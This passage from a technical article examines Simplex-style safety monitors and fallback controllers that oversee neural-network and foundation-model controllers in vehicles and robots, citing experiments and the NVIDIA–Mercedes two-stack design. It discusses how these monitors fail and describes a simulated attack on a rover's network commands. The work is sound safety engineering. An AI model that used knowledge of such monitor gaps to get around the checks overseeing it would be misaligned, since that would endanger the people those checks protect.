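The rover can stop in the corridor and wait for someone to restart it. Stopping on a motorway is more dangerous. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the front car's fallback brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car hits the front car at a relative speed of 12 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² would give the driver behind enough time, but the front car would need 150 m to stop instead of 56 m, so the monitor would have to take over much earlier.

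Aircraft have a similar problem. A multicopter can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a route clear of terrain and other traffic.

If no safe state exists or the fallback cannot reach one, the vehicle can crash even though the monitor switched as designed. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, recorded many such crashes in simulated races between one-tenth-scale model cars. They put a Simplex design around three controllers: one that followed the centre line of the track, one that steered towards the widest gap, and a neural network that steered from camera images.

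Every 50 ms, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. It switched to the fallback if any position overlapped a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. The fallback also steered towards the widest gap, but drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if an obstacle came within 0.5 m.

Musau and colleagues tested each controller in twelve settings, varying the speed, the obstacles and the number of opponents. They made five one-minute runs per setting, which gives these totals:

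| Controller | Runs with a collision, no fallback | Runs with a collision, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The fallback prevented most of the network's collisions but made the gap follower worse. With the fallback, the gap follower collided ten times, all at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents, a setting where it had no collisions before the fallback was added. Musau and colleagues don't explain this. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so a car that slowed to 0.3 m/s may have got in their way, but the gap follower had no collisions with the same fallback when there were more opponents.

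Nobody had verified this fallback, and the monitor checked only whether the current command would lead to a collision within a second, not whether the fallback could recover. Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions in later runs by making the monitor check further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

### Does the model match the vehicle?

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. A neural network steers, and a simple baseline controller takes over when the robot strays too far from the path or points too far away from it. The baseline controller aims for a point on the path 1 m ahead and drives at up to 0.5 m/s.

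To find the recoverable set, they simulated the baseline controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.2 million runs. In the states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They then tested the whole design in a more detailed simulator, on a track with square corners, running each controller 30 times. To make the test harder, they also used a network whose training they had stopped early.

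| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Under-trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Under-trained network with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.50 m/s |

With the fallback, both networks stayed within the 1 m limit, but both exceeded the analysis's predicted worst case of 0.681 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936 m deviation to sharp corners, which their analysis had not covered. The robot met its requirement because the limit happened to be 0.319 m above the predicted worst case, and a narrower pavement would have exposed the error in the analysis.

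An assessor should compare the vehicle's path during every fallback with the predicted worst case. If the vehicle goes beyond that worst case, the model that predicted it is wrong, even if no harm resulted.

The model also has to cover other road users. The racing cars' monitor assumed that each opponent would keep its speed and direction for the next second. If an opponent swerves when it is close enough, no fallback can avoid it. Engineers can make the monitor allow for every physically possible swerve, but the car could then hardly overtake anyone.

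### Does the switch come in time on the real computer?

The racing cars' monitor ran under ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will finish. On the model car's own computer at 1 m/s, the monitor had 25 ms for each calculation and took about 9 ms on average, and 0.03 per cent of the calculations were late. But the longest calculation in each run averaged 31.6 ms, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so in some runs the longest one probably exceeded the 50 ms between decisions. With a limit of 10 ms, 1.6 per cent of the calculations were late, or about 19 a minute.

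During a 50 ms delay, a model car at 1 m/s travels only 5 cm, but a real car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m. Assessors therefore need the longest delay measured under the heaviest load on the computer that will go into the vehicle, and the monitor's safety margin has to cover that delay.

Nesti and colleagues also built a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. Its network has 4 ms to respond, and the slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 ms. Because 10,000 responses take only 40 seconds, a longer test could easily produce a late one. This would reduce performance but would not be dangerous by itself, because the monitor runs separately under a real-time operating system and can switch to the baseline controller if the network's answer doesn't arrive. A delay in the monitor, however, can cause an accident.

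To save time, however, this monitor checks the pendulum's current state and doesn't predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacts. They didn't see this happen in their tests, but the Simplex proof requires the prediction.

### How often does the fallback take over needlessly?

On the track with square corners, the delivery robot was no faster with the fully trained network and the fallback than with the baseline controller alone, and it strayed further from the path. The learned controller therefore added risk there without any benefit. One reason is that the baseline controller keeps control for at least 12.45 s after each switch, its longest settling time in simulation. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, which is most of one side of the track. On a gently curving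 track, where the fallback was needed less, the combination was 9 per cent faster than the baseline controller alone.

Returning control sooner would help, but it would increase the risk of switching back and forth. The racing car returned control after 30 consecutive safe commands, which took 1.5 s.

Caution about the model also causes needless switches. Musau and colleagues made their monitor allow for errors in the car's physical parameters, such as its acceleration constant, and measured how much of the time the neural network still drove:

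| Error allowed in the parameters | Network drives, exact position known | Network drives, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

A monitor that allows for a 45 per cent error is so cautious that the car hardly uses its network. Engineers can reduce needless switches to the fallback by measuring the vehicle more accurately, which lets them narrow the allowance without weakening the proof.

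Testers can find out how many interventions were needless by rerunning each one in simulation with the fallback disabled. If the vehicle stays safe in 99 of 100 reruns, those 99 interventions were needless, and the safety case should weigh the harm they could do against the accidents the fallback prevents.

### Are the two channels independent?

ASIL decomposition requires the network and the fallback to be independent. Testers can check this by crashing the network, overloading its processor, interrupting a power supply or replacing the network's output with the worst possible command, and seeing whether the fallback still works.

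Nesti and colleagues ran both channels on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. Each machine has its own processor cores and memory, and the hypervisor limits how much one can slow down the other. This protects the monitor if the network crashes or an attacker takes over the network's machine. But a fault in the chip or the hypervisor could still stop both channels.

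The rover's safety argument also relies on the network, even though the network is supposed to be untrusted, and no hypervisor can remove this dependence. The monitor limits the rover's speed if an obstacle enters either of two zones around it, and stops it if an obstacle enters a third. Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones at close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller to avoid false stops in a corridor 2 m wide, and argued that this was safe because the network never commands more than 1 m/s.

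A simulated attack doubled the network's commands, which allowed speeds of up to 2 m/s. The rover reached the end of the corridor without a stop. But at twice the speed it needs about four times the distance to brake, and one successful run doesn't show that the side zones are large enough. A speed limiter in the monitor's half of the computer would fix the safety argument.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

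Mercedes-Benz uses a related design in a production car, the CLA, which runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software for Level 2 driver assistance. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise and remains responsible. In January 2026, NVIDIA expected the system to be on US roads by the end of the year. The company describes an end-to-end AI stack "for core driving" beside a "parallel classical safety stack". The classical stack addresses a problem that NVIDIA researcher Marco Pavone acknowledges in the company's announcement of its Halos safety system, where he says that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

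Public accounts differ on how the car chooses between the stacks. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a second-hand report of an NVIDIA demonstration, says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist*, a press report reposted on the site aggregoctt, describes a rules-based guardrail that catches the AI's mistakes.

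Whether the car uses a guardrail or a combined score matters for the safety case. A guardrail rejects an unsafe path however comfortable it is, as a Simplex monitor does. If the car adds safety and comfort into one score, a smooth path with a small risk of collision could score higher than a safe path with hard braking. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned a "policy and safety evaluator". This evaluator may decide which path the car takes, but an assessor would need to know the actual rule it uses.

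The companies' statements about independence are also general. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and NVIDIA calls the classical side a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". That suggests separate perception software, which would be an advantage over a monitor that reuses the network's output. But RoboHorizon reports that the demonstration car used only cameras and radar and ran everything on a single chip. If both stacks depend on the same camera, a low sun could blind both. An assessor would need to know which sensors feed each stack and what happens when the chip fails.

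Kani cites several independent assessments, but most of them concern other parts of the car:

| Assessment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's Best Performer of 2025 | Protection in crashes, and assistance such as emergency braking and lane keeping |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | The operating system, DriveOS 6.0 |
| TÜV SÜD certificate for ISO/SAE 21434 | NVIDIA's cybersecurity processes |
| TÜV Rheinland assessment against United Nations rules | Safety requirements for complex electronic systems in DRIVE AV |

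The TÜV Rheinland assessment is the most relevant to this question, but Kani reports only that NVIDIA completed it successfully. None of these results shows what share of dangerous AI paths the classical stack catches.

Mercedes's head of active safety says in Heise's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* that the system made the correct decision 90 per cent of the time in a Stuttgart test almost a year before the planned launch. The driver would have had to intervene the rest of the time. The figure covers the combined system at an early stage, so it doesn't show which stack was at fault or how well the finished car drives.

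For now, the main fallback is the driver. Mercedes calls the system a co-driver rather than autonomous driving, according to Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System*. Unlike many monitors, a driver has independent perception. But at 50 km/h, the car travels 21 m before a driver with a 1.5 s reaction time starts braking, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may not react at all. The two stacks may well make the car safer to supervise, but the public evidence doesn't support a claim that it would be safe without supervision.

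### Fallbacks for foundation models

NVIDIA also deploys Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, in DRIVE AV's end-to-end stack. Alpamayo is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such models can handle situations that no programmer anticipated, but this also makes their behaviour harder to specify.

Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for such systems that uses a Simplex architecture as the last line of defence. The foundation model proposes actions, but it keeps control only while a monitor can confirm the conditions for safe operation. If an action would break a safety constraint, a shield rejects or changes it. If the model's assumptions fail more generally, for example because the weather is outside the ODD, a verified controller takes over.

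This monitor would check the perception software's uncertainty as well as distances. Zheng and colleagues want the software to report how uncertain each output is and to label an object "unknown" when it cannot classify it. The monitor could then slow the car before any measured distance became dangerous. This would help when the software reports high uncertainty or an unknown object, but not when it misses a pedestrian and reports low uncertainty.

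Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a monitor cannot check every property that engineers can prove at design time. Some depend on future behaviour or on physical quantities that no sensor measures. For example, a car can't measure how much tyre grip is available until it brakes or turns hard. Engineers may have to set a threshold from tests instead, and the researchers stress that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee. They propose a research agenda and don't report an experiment on the complete design.

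### Which hazards a fallback covers

A fallback can carry the claim that a car will not hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors have measured. Engineers can state this requirement in terms of distances and speeds and prove that the fallback meets it, as with the car facing a wall. The claim holds as long as the road surface, sensor errors and delays stay within the limits used in the proof. The claim is weaker for moving obstacles, because the proof then also depends on assumptions about what other people will do.

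A fallback doesn't protect against an obstacle that no channel perceives. Suppose a dark strip of lorry tyre lies on the road at night, too low for the radar and too faint for the camera. Given its data, the monitor correctly calculates that the road ahead is clear. A third kind of sensor or a lower speed limit at night might reduce the risk, but the engineers would still have to measure how often all the sensors miss the same object.

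A fallback also can't enforce a requirement that nobody can state as a safe set. If a police officer waves cars away from an empty road, a car that takes the road anyway may still meet every distance and speed limit the monitor checks. Zheng and colleagues give the example "select a safe landing site". A drone's monitor can check that a site is flat, wide and free of obstacles, but an empty railway line could pass all three checks. Engineers can add a rule against railway lines once they think of it. For the cases they haven't thought of, safety still depends on the learned component, and the evidence for it has to come from the component's data, tests and record in service.
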